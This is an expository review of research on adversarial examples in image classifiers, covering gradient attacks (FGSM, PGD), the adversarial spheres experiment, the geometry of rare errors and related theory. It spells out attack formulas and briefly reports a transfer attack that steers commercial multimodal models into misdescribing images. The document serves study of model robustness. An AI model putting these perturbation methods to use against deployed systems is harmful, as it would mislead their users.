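# Why adversarial examples exist: what adversarial spheres, later theory and defence papers have explained

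## What is an adversarial example, and what must an explanation account for?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it. The best-known examples are photographs. An attacker takes a photograph that a network labels correctly and changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the network then labels it wrongly, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the time. They made almost invisible changes to photographs that AlexNet recognised until it labelled every one "ostrich". The cause is still in dispute. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found no widely accepted explanation, and Salvatore, Fort and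 Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call the origins mysterious.

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. When the input is an image, the classifier receives it as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. Each photograph is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. An adversarial example is a point just across the boundary from one that the classifier labels correctly.

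"Just across" needs a measure of distance, and the literature mostly uses two. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, with colour values running from 0 to 1, so the attacker may shift each value by about 3% of its range. If the attacker shifts all 3,072 values by the full amount, the ℓ∞ size of the change is still 8/255, or about 0.031, but its ℓ2 length is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, and would be greater in an image with more pixels.

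Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which no allowed change produces an error. Nobody can try every allowed change, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Salvatore and colleagues examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%, which no attack could lower further.

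### Finding one with a gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The tool is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per colour value: its sign shows whether raising that value raises or lowers the loss, and its size shows how fast. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

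x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every coordinate moves by exactly ε, up where the gradient of the loss is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other change within the same ℓ∞ limit would increase it more. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, the change is visible, but the digits are still easy for a person to read. A type of network that misclassifies about 1% of clean digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

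The loss of a real network bends, so several small steps do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

where α is a small step and Π returns the point to the allowed region, in the ℓ∞ case by clipping any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from random starting points inside that region. Against a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist such attacks, one gradient step left an accuracy of 56.1%, seven PGD steps left 50.0%, and twenty left 45.8%. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images. The runs ended at widely separated points whose losses were nearly the same, so the attacker does not need a lucky start.

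### Three definitions that usually agree

All of this takes for granted that a slight change leaves the true label as it was. For a clear photograph and a small ε that is safe. In a theorem it is an assumption, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, showed how much hangs on it. Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling, x for the original input and x′ for a nearby altered one. They found three definitions in use:

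- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the classifier's answer has changed;
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the original's true label;
- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the altered input is itself misclassified.

If the classifier is right about x, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree. If no allowed change alters the true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. When both conditions hold, all three definitions are equivalent. Experiments on photographs usually meet both conditions, so experimenters seldom need to say which definition they mean.

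The three definitions can give very different results for a perfect classifier. It has no errors, so no attack on it can succeed under the error-region definition. But it still has a decision boundary, and any input close to that boundary counts as vulnerable under the other two definitions.

Diochnos and colleagues also worked out a case with the opposite gap, where an error is much closer than a change in prediction. Inputs are random strings of bits, distance is the number of flipped bits, and a rule answers "yes" only when certain bits are all 1. The true rule checks two bits, and the learned rule checks those two and 98 more. A random string has about 50 zeros among the hundred bits, so changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 flips, and the rule looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. Reaching an error takes at most two or three flips, because setting the two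 bits that the true rule checks to 1 makes the right answer "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no".

The definition of an adversarial example determines what a theorem can establish. A result such as "rare errors lie close to most inputs" is about the error region and assumes that the classifier makes some errors. The result for adversarial spheres, an artificial task whose inputs lie on two spheres, is of this kind. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) also gives versions about changes in prediction, which assume only that the classifier doesn't give the same answer everywhere. These hold even for a perfect classifier, so they can't by themselves show that a classifier makes errors.

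Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a much wider meaning, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if it didn't start from a correctly handled one. That makes sense for security, where an attacker has no reason to keep changes small. The puzzle about causes comes from the narrow meaning, because errors on bizarre inputs are expected, but it is surprising that a network errs on an input that looks the same as one it got right.

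### The facts to be explained

Errors lie near almost every input. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. In a modern measurement, an otherwise good CIFAR-10 network likewise has 0% robust accuracy. These errors are also easy to find, since one gradient step is often enough.

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on one half raised the error of a network trained on the other only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged those changes by about 40 to 60%, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for matching noise.

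Adversarial examples still transfer between current systems. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images using only openly available image encoders, with no access to the models they meant to fool. The altered images steered ten commercial multimodal models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, towards a description of a different picture in 77.1% of attempts on average. This rate required a method built for the purpose, as two earlier attacks using the same encoders succeeded in only 36.2% and 44.0% of attempts. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested simpler transfer attacks among models with attack-resistant encoders. It found that transfer was strong between models with encoders from the same family but limited across families, even where the models shared the same language model. An explanation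 should account for why adversarial examples transfer and why they don't always do so.

People mostly do not share these errors, but some small changes do fool them. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) confirmed that small changes computed on ordinary networks barely affect what people see. When the changes were computed on networks trained for robustness, with an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of human answers no longer named the original category. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) likewise found that images that fool the most robust networks often fool people. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) sets a stricter test, which counts people as vulnerable only if a small change to any image can make them see any class chosen in advance, such as a crocodile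 instead of bananas. It conjectures that people are not vulnerable in this sense. An explanation must therefore account for why *ordinary* networks err on changes that people ignore.

Last, random noise of the same size seldom fools a classifier. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) explains why. Suppose the decision boundary near an input is flat. The best attack moves straight towards it, but a random step in d dimensions typically moves the input only about 1/√d of the step's length in that direction. Random noise must therefore be about √d times longer than the best attack to cross the boundary, or roughly 400 times longer for a typical ImageNet photograph. The same holds for curved boundaries as long as the curvature is small.

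They checked the geometry by confining the attacker to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d input dimensions, which should multiply the smallest change needed by √(d/m). Across four image networks, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker does, which can still be invisible in a large photograph.

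Resistance to noise is a further property of trained networks that accuracy on clean images does not guarantee, as an example from *PixelDefend* (2017) shows. Its CIFAR-10 network scored 92.0% on clean images and 87.3% on images with random changes of up to 8/255. If the network is altered to answer at random whenever a model of natural images rates the input as improbable, its accuracy falls only to about 90.6% on clean images but to 11.0% on the noisy ones.

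Gorton and Lewis would add more facts to the list, including that adversarial changes look like noise and that it is hard to train networks to withstand them. The five facts above are already difficult to reconcile with the earliest explanations.

### Pockets and linearity

Szegedy and colleagues suggested, only as a possibility, that adversarial examples might form a set that has extremely low probability but is dense. A test set would then almost never contain an adversarial example, even though one would lie near every test input. They compared the set to the rational numbers, which have total length zero on the number line but occur in every interval.

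*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) made the analogy exact with a toy classifier, though its own explanation is the angle of the decision boundary. The classifier has to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it is right on irrational numbers and wrong on rational ones. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the error rate is zero, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. This proves that a classifier can have a negligible error rate and still have errors near every input. It doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues pointed to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks but gave no mechanism.

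Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the opposite cause, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Suppose a linear classifier separates cats from dogs by a score w · x + b, where w holds one weight per coordinate of the input x and a positive score means "cat". If an attacker adds a change η to x, the score changes by w · η. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, the attacker lowers the score most by shifting every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n coordinates with an average absolute weight of m.

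Suppose a CIFAR-sized image has a score of +2, which under the standard logistic formula is 88% confidence in "cat", and every weight is +0.05 or −0.05. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can lower the score by 0.0314 × 0.05, or about 0.0016, per coordinate. Across all 3,072 coordinates, the score falls by 4.82 to −2.82, which is 94% confidence in "dog". If the attacker instead shifts each coordinate up or down by coin toss, the change to the image has the same size in either norm, but the contributions nearly cancel and the score typically changes by only 0.0016 × √3,072, or about 0.09.

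| Input | Coordinates (n) | Score change, signs chosen against the weights | Typical score change, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy input | 10 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 1.23 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 4.82 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 236 | 0.61 |

This explains much of the list, including why one gradient step is enough and why noise fails. It also offers an account of transfer, because models that learn similar weights for the same task will be vulnerable in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing the wrong answers of different models. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified the deep network's adversarial examples, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%.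 The researchers also traced single images along the attack direction and found long unbroken stretches where the model was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets.

The argument has gaps. The εmn formula grows with n only if the average weight keeps its size as coordinates are added. If the weights shrank in proportion to 1/n while scores on clean images held up, higher resolution would not make the classifier more vulnerable. Linearity also doesn't determine how small a change can cause an error. Szegedy and colleagues had trained three linear classifiers on MNIST that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. The average change needed to cause errors was 0.062, 0.10 and 0.14 per pixel, with test errors of 7.4%, 9.4% and 20% respectively. The number of dimensions was the same each time, so the difference must come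 from the learned weights.

Deep networks are also less linear than the hypothesis suggests. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against large one-step attacks had no resistance to PGD. If the loss were close to linear across the allowed region, one step would find the worst change, and PGD would gain nothing by taking more. The linear description was more accurate at smaller ε. I think linearity describes a network's behaviour close to an input better than pockets do, but it doesn't explain why training produces that behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves noted that a deep network can represent functions that resist small changes.

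### Existence, ease and the human difference

Much of the later disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: why errors exist near an input, why they are easy to find, and why people do not make them too. The definitions above state only that a bad x′ exists within some distance. Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding it might be computationally infeasible. A theorem could therefore prove that every classifier with a 1% error rate has errors close to most inputs and still not explain why a single gradient step finds them. The linear argument better explains why errors are easy to find, because it gives the direction in which to change the input.

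Neither kind of argument does much to explain why people aren't fooled by the same changes as networks. A theorem that covers every classifier that makes some errors also covers a human observer, so it cannot explain why a change fools the network but not the observer. And if "true label" means what people see, then people have no errors by definition and the theorem does not apply to them. To explain the difference, a theory has to identify something about how networks learn, or what they learn from, that does not hold for human vision.

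## What did the adversarial spheres experiment find?

To measure how close errors lie to most inputs, researchers have to know which inputs can occur, and nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced photographs with an artificial task that they could describe completely. They wanted to find out whether a network with almost no errors would still have errors near most inputs, and why.

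### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The inputs are points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. Half of the inputs come from each sphere, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point lies on. Most of the experiments used 500 dimensions. To draw a point, the researchers took a vector of 500 independent random numbers from a bell curve, rescaled it to length 1 and, for the outer sphere, multiplied it by 1.3. This makes every point on a given sphere equally likely.

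The correct answer depends only on the length of the input. Labelling inputs shorter than 1.15 "inner" and longer ones "outer" classifies every point correctly, with a margin of 0.15 on each side. The researchers could draw unlimited fresh points and vary the number of dimensions. They could also train networks capable of representing a perfect rule, so any remaining errors had to come from the training or the data. They chose the outer sphere's radius of 1.3 somewhat arbitrarily and didn't study in detail how the results depend on it.

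The attack is PGD with a different final step in each iteration. After moving the point towards the wrong answer, it rescales the point to its original length, which puts it back on the sphere where it started. The true label therefore cannot change, and the altered point is exactly as probable as the original. The attack also tests an idea popular at the time, that adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of natural data.

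The researchers stopped the attack at the first misclassified point when they wanted to estimate the distance to the nearest error. When they wanted to find the worst errors, they let it run until it made no more progress.

### Errors near almost every point

The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. It trained for a million steps, with 50 new points at each step, or 50 million points in all. Gilmer and colleagues then found no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, which puts the true error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million at 95% confidence.

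The attack still found errors on the sphere, at a mean distance of only 0.18 from randomly chosen points. The table compares this with the other distances in the task.

| From a random point on the inner sphere to | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| the nearest point found between the spheres that the network labels "outer" | 0.08 |
| the ideal boundary, at length 1.15 | 0.15 |
| the nearest error found on the inner sphere itself | 0.18 |
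| the outer sphere | 0.30 |
| another random point on the inner sphere | 1.41 |

Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are all far apart. Among 10,000 of them, the closest pair was 1.25 apart. Even with about 25 million training points on the inner sphere, the geometry implies that a new point is about 1.2 from the nearest one. The network's errors are therefore much closer to a typical test point than any training example is.

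The change of 0.18 looks less impressive beside the gap of 0.3 between the spheres, because it is 60% of the smallest change that can turn an inner point into an outer one. Spread evenly over 500 coordinates, it moves each one by about 0.008, which is about 18% of the typical size of an inner point's coordinate, 0.045. Attacks on photographs are often invisible, so the toy task reproduces the effect in a milder form.

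Errors are closer when the attacker may leave the sphere. The nearest point between the spheres that the network labelled "outer" was 0.08 away on average. It lay about 1.07 from the centre, roughly halfway from the inner sphere to the ideal boundary. All these distances are upper limits, because PGD can miss a closer error.

Random noise does not raise the error rate here. If you move a uniformly random point on the sphere a fixed distance along it in a random direction, the new point is also uniformly random. It is therefore misclassified exactly as often as a fresh test point, which is less than about once in seven million tries.

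Gilmer and colleagues also took flat slices through the 500-dimensional space to examine the decision boundary. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary was close to the ideal circle of radius 1.15. In a slice containing a direction found by the worst-case attack, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently labelled some points "inner" even though their distance from the centre was over 2. In a slice along two such directions, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. Random test points would almost never land in this misclassified region because it takes up so little of the sphere.

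The effect depended on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the same kind of network trained on only 100 points made no errors anywhere on the two circles. In the first version of their paper, the researchers said they could train a network without findable errors in at most about 60 dimensions. In the revised version, they report finding no errors below 100 dimensions. A failed search doesn't prove that there are no errors, but the contrast with 500 dimensions is sharp. *Distance Learner* (2022), which introduced a method for training a network to predict how far a point is from each class, repeated the experiment with the same radii. It again found adversarial examples for classifiers with no test errors, including in a 500-dimensional space.

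Gilmer and colleagues explained the closeness with a theorem: on a high-dimensional sphere, any set of errors that covers a fixed share of the surface lies near most of the other points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says this alone is likely not a full explanation of practical adversarial examples. The theorem also assumes that the errors exist. To find out where they come from, the researchers analysed a network simple enough to solve with algebra.

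### A network whose errors can be calculated

The quadratic network has one hidden layer. It multiplies the input x by a matrix W, squares each of the resulting numbers, adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a number b:

output = w · ‖Wx‖² + b

A positive output means "outer" and a negative one "inner". Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and another rotation. The last rotation doesn't change the length of the result, so it drops out of ‖Wx‖². If z is the input after the first rotation and sᵢ is the stretch along axis i, then ‖Wx‖² is the sum of the terms sᵢ²zᵢ². Setting the output to zero gives the decision boundary:

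α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where αᵢ = −w·sᵢ²/b

This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, with half-width 1/√αᵢ along axis i. The network labels a point "inner" if the left-hand side is below 1 and "outer" if it is above 1.

The coefficients α determine whether errors exist. On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the coefficients. Its maximum is the largest coefficient, reached where that coefficient's axis meets the sphere, so the inner sphere is free of errors only if no coefficient is above 1. On the outer sphere the squares add up to R², or 1.69, so the minimum is 1.69 times the smallest coefficient. The outer sphere is therefore free of errors only if no coefficient is below 1/R², or about 0.592. The network is perfect if and only if every coefficient lies in [1/R², 1], which means that the ellipsoid fits between the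 two spheres.

A network can fail this test on every coefficient and still be extremely accurate. Suppose that 250 coefficients are 0.496 and the other 250 are 1.096. The ellipsoid extends beyond the outer sphere along the first 250 axes, where its half-width is 1.42, and cuts inside the inner sphere along the other 250, where its half-width is 0.955. But a random inner point has about half of its squared length in each group of axes, so the left-hand side is close to the average coefficient, 0.796, and the network correctly classifies the point as inner.

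The error rate on the inner sphere follows from the way the points are drawn. If u is a list of 500 independent bell-curve numbers, then z = u/‖u‖ is a random inner point, and the network errs on it when the sum of the terms (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is above zero. This sum has mean μ = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance σ² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². Because it has many independent terms, it roughly follows a bell curve, and the error rate is about Φ(μ/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. (The formula in the main text of *Adversarial Spheres* lacks a square root and has a sign wrong, but the derivation in the appendix is correct.) In the example:

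μ = 250 × (−0.504) + 250 × 0.096 = −102

σ² = 2 × (250 × 0.504² + 250 × 0.096²) ≈ 131.6, so σ ≈ 11.47

error rate ≈ Φ(−102/11.47) = Φ(−8.89) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁹

The outer sphere gives almost the same figure. Gilmer and colleagues warn that the bell-curve approximation may be inaccurate this far into the tail, though it matched the measured error rate wherever errors were common enough to count. In this example, the probability of an error can be calculated exactly. The network errs when the 250 axes with the larger coefficient hold more than 84% of the squared length, which has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻³⁶, too small for any test set to reveal the problem.

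The 84% figure also gives the distance from a typical inner point to the nearest error. Half of the point's 500 coordinates have the larger coefficient, and the lengths of that half and the other half are the sine and cosine of an angle. The angle is 45° at a typical point and has to be 66.4° for the first half to hold 84% of the squared length. An attacker makes this 21.4° turn by enlarging the first half and shrinking the second, which moves the point a straight-line distance of about 0.37 on a sphere of radius 1. That is about twice the distance measured for the ReLU network and more than the gap between the spheres, so a rule can have every coefficient wrong without having errors as close as the ReLU network's.

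The errors are so close to typical points because many coefficients are wrong together. If instead one coefficient were 1.1 and the other 499 were 0.796, a point would be misclassified only if at least 67% of its squared length lay on a single axis. The probability of that is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and a typical point would have to move about 0.9 to reach an error. When 250 coefficients are wrong in the same direction, the attacker can exploit all of them at once. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument also relies on effects adding up across many dimensions.

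### Training towards and away from a perfect rule

After training on 50 million fresh points, the quadratic network had all 500 coefficients in the permitted interval, which proves that it makes no errors anywhere on either sphere. Searching for errors with an attack could not prove this for the ReLU network.

When the network trained on a fixed set of one million points, going through them many times, it again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were outside the permitted interval. Gilmer and colleagues give the number as 325 of 500 in the text of the revised paper and 394 in a figure caption, with estimated error rates of about 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹ respectively.

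To test whether training had just not found the perfect solution yet, the researchers started the network at a perfect solution, where it gave "outer" a probability of 0.0016 on inner points and 0.9994 on outer points. Within 1,000 training steps, the attack could find errors again. The average loss on test points kept falling while the loss at the worst points rose steeply.

This can happen because cross-entropy, the loss in these experiments, rewards higher confidence even on points that the network already classifies correctly. Starting from a perfect rule, training can raise the average confidence on a million points by moving some coefficients out of the permitted interval. The resulting errors do not add to the loss, because none of those points lies where the errors occur.

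A quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units can have at most 1,000 nonzero coefficients. In 2,000 dimensions, at least 1,000 coefficients must therefore be zero, well below the 0.592 needed to avoid errors, so the network must misclassify some points on the outer sphere. Yet after training, such a network had estimated error rates of only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

A simpler rule uses only half of the input and is still almost never wrong. It adds up the squares of the first 1,000 of 2,000 coordinates and compares the total with a threshold of 0.63. The total averages about 0.5 for inner points, with a standard deviation of 0.016, and about 0.845 for outer points, with a standard deviation of 0.027, so the threshold is about eight standard deviations from both averages. As the number of dimensions grows, a network needs a smaller share of the input to be accurate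 on average, but it still needs all of it to be perfect. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a network with no errors may have to be much larger than one with very few.

### Can another method solve the task?

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) showed that the failure with a million points was not due to too little information in the data. Its method is nearly perfect on the spheres with a modest amount of data, even under attack.

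Garg and colleagues' method relies on the predictable distances between random points in high dimensions. Two random inner points are almost always about √2, or 1.41, apart. The distance is about 1.84 for two random outer points and about 1.64 for an inner and an outer point. The method treats the training points as nodes in a network and joins any two that are closer than a threshold, which is 1.49 for these radii. This joins all the inner points to each other and leaves every outer point unconnected. A new point joins the inner group if it is an inner point and otherwise stays unconnected.

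They turn this pattern into numbers using the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are joined. Some of these eigenvectors have the same value at all points in a connected group, so a simple linear classifier can use them to identify which kind of point it is given.

They proved that this works for all but a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension, and that it tolerates changes of up to (R − 1)/8. With R = 1.3 that is 0.0375, about half the distance at which the ReLU network typically failed when the attacker could leave the sphere, so the theorem doesn't prove that the spectral method is more robust than that network. The method probably tolerates more than the theorem guarantees, though, because a typical outer point has to move at least 0.15 to come within the threshold of an inner training point.

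Its success also depends heavily on the task, because in high dimensions the radii can be calculated almost exactly from pairwise distances. A nearest-neighbour classifier also uses distances, but it fails badly. It gives each input the label of the closest training point, and an outer point is usually closer to inner points (typical distance 1.64) than to other outer points (1.84), so the classifier labels it "inner".

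In *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, Głuch and Urbanke (2019) used the spheres to test a more general method. They start with any accurate classifier and randomly divide the space into small cells. Every point in a cell gets the original classifier's most common answer on data from that cell. If the cells are narrower than the gap between the classes, no cell contains both classes, and the new classifier's error rate is at most double the original's. An attacker can change the answer only by moving a point into another cell.

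High dimensions weaken this protection, because most of the points in a cell are close to one of its walls. For general data in d dimensions, the guaranteed perturbation size shrinks in proportion to 1/d. On the 500-dimensional spheres, accepting a 10% risk that a point lies too close to a wall gives a guarantee against changes of about 0.3 × 0.1/500, or 0.00006, up to a constant factor. Comparing a point's length with 1.15 is enough to classify the spheres robustly, but a general recipe that doesn't use the spheres' geometry can guarantee very little of that robustness.

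### When the true label changes and the answer doesn't

The networks that ignore part of their input have a weakness that the on-sphere attack only partly reveals. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that measures the length of the first 490 of 500 coordinates and ignores the last ten. It classifies nearly 100% of random test points correctly, because the ten ignored coordinates usually hold only 2% of the squared length.

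An attacker can exploit the ignored coordinates in two ways. The first is to start from a point on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses, and enlarge the ten that it ignores, keeping the total length at 1.3. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now labels it "inner". The second is to start from a point on the inner sphere and enlarge only the ten ignored coordinates until the total length is 1.3. The point is then on the outer sphere, but the classifier still labels it "inner".

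Jacobsen and colleagues call the result of this second attack an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning that the true label changes but the classifier's answer doesn't. Of the three definitions that Diochnos and colleagues compared, only the error-region definition counts it as a success for the attacker. Each attack works from only one sphere, so a researcher who tested only for changed answers would find no successful attacks from the inner sphere.

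For a typical point, the attack from the outer sphere needs a change of about 0.47 and the attack from the inner sphere about 0.70, both larger than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. The construction proves that two kinds of failure exist, but not that either is close to most points.

To get evidence beyond the toy task, the researchers altered MNIST digits by up to 0.3 per pixel, trying to change which digit people see. They succeeded for 21% of the images. On those images, classifiers trained to withstand changes of that size almost always still gave the original label. This kind of training can therefore teach a network to ignore changes that should alter its answer.

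### The dispute over uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, also used spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, to study why large networks do well on new data. Proofs that a classifier will do well usually rely on uniform convergence, which means that, for a typical data set, every classifier that training might produce has an error rate on that set close to its true error rate. They used the spheres to argue that such proofs must sometimes fail.

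A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units made steadily fewer errors on random test points as its training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Every training point was then moved straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and given that sphere's label. The trained network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were about 60,000 of them.

If a point is uniformly random on the inner sphere, then 1.1 times that point is uniformly random on the outer one, so the moved points form a typical data set. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for typical data sets. The trained network has an error rate of 100% on the moved points, while its true error rate is close to zero. Any valid bound on the difference must therefore be close to 100%, which makes it useless.

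Nagarajan points out in the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) that the proof needs a whole set of misclassified points that corresponds to the training set and is not arbitrary, so the on-sphere errors that Gilmer and colleagues found would not have been enough. The moved points are errors of the kind that Jacobsen and colleagues described, because a step of 0.1 changes the true label but not the network's answer. Slices through the space showed the decision boundary bending around the training points, so that the nearest point of the other class fell on the wrong side. Around random test points, the boundary usually ran between the spheres, as it should. Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has many microscopic irregularities.

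Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, found a more particular cause. They studied networks in the limit of infinitely many hidden units, where an explicit formula gives the result of training. The networks had no bias terms (constants added to a layer's result) except at the output. Without that last one, multiplying an input by 1.1 would simply multiply the output by 1.1. The sign of the output would stay the same, and the network could not tell the two spheres apart. With an output bias, moving a point from radius r to radius r′ changes the output f as follows:

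f(moved point) = (r′/r) · f(point) + (1 − r′/r) · B

B is the same for every point and grows with the size of the bias and the number of training points. Bachmann and colleagues used radii of 1 and 1.11 and the label +1 for inner points. The trained network fits its training points exactly, so its output for an inner training point is +1. Moving that point to the outer sphere changes the output to 1.11 − 0.11B, which is correctly negative only if B is above about 10.1. For an outer training point moved to the inner sphere, B must be above about 9.1. A smaller B can be enough for new points, because training hasn't fixed their outputs at +1 or −1. The network can therefore classify random test points correctly and still get every moved training point wrong.

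The formula predicts that accuracy on the moved points jumps from zero to about a half and then to 100% as B grows. Experiments in 100 dimensions showed these jumps at the predicted values of B. More training data removed the problem, as did a larger output bias without extra data. The larger bias also worked in an ordinary network with 1,000 units per hidden layer. The explanation fits another result from Nagarajan and Kolter, who saw no such effect when the outer sphere had a radius of 2. At that radius, the two thresholds for B are only 1 and 2.

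Bachmann and colleagues concluded that the moved-point errors come from combining an unusual data set, in which only length matters, with networks that rely mainly on direction. This is good evidence that those errors are not a general defect of neural networks. It doesn't explain the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found, since their attack keeps the length fixed and changes only the direction. But it does show how the spheres differ from photographs. Only a change in length can alter the true label on the spheres, whereas multiplying every pixel value in a photograph by 1.1 makes the picture slightly brighter and leaves its subject unchanged.

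## Why do rare errors lie close to most points in high dimensions?

In the spheres experiment, a network that made no errors on 20 million random test points still had an error about 0.18 from a typical point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, the revised version of *Adversarial Spheres*, explained this with a theorem that holds for every classifier. The theorem relates two quantities. Let the error set E be all the points that a classifier gets wrong. Then μ(E) is the probability that a random point falls in E, and d(E) is the average distance from a random point to the nearest point of E. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions,

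d(E) is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the value below which 99% of a standard bell curve lies. The proof depends on where most of the surface area of a high-dimensional sphere lies and on which shape of error set stays farthest from the rest of the sphere.

### Most of the sphere lies near any equator

A point's height can be measured along any axis through the centre of the sphere. It is 1 at one pole, −1 at the other and 0 on the equator. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so the average squared height is 1/n. A typical height is therefore about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions.

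Slicing the sphere shows how quickly the surface thins out away from the equator. The points at height h form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − h²), and the amount of surface near that height is proportional to

(1 − h²)^((n − 3)/2)

On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere the exponent is 0, so bands that are equally tall have the same area wherever they lie. In 500 dimensions the exponent is 248.5. A thin band at height 0.1 has 8% of the area of an equally tall band at the equator, and one at height 0.2 has 0.004%.

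For large n, this curve is almost a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry* (Kavruk, 2010) gives the exact result that the distribution of the height multiplied by √n approaches a standard bell curve as n grows. About 95% of the 500-dimensional sphere therefore lies within a height of 0.088 of the equator, compared with 8.8% of an ordinary sphere.

The axis was arbitrary, so this is true of every equator. A typical point can be close to nearly every equator because its length is spread over 500 coordinates, nearly all of which are small. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, any set with a reasonable share of the probability lies close to almost all points.

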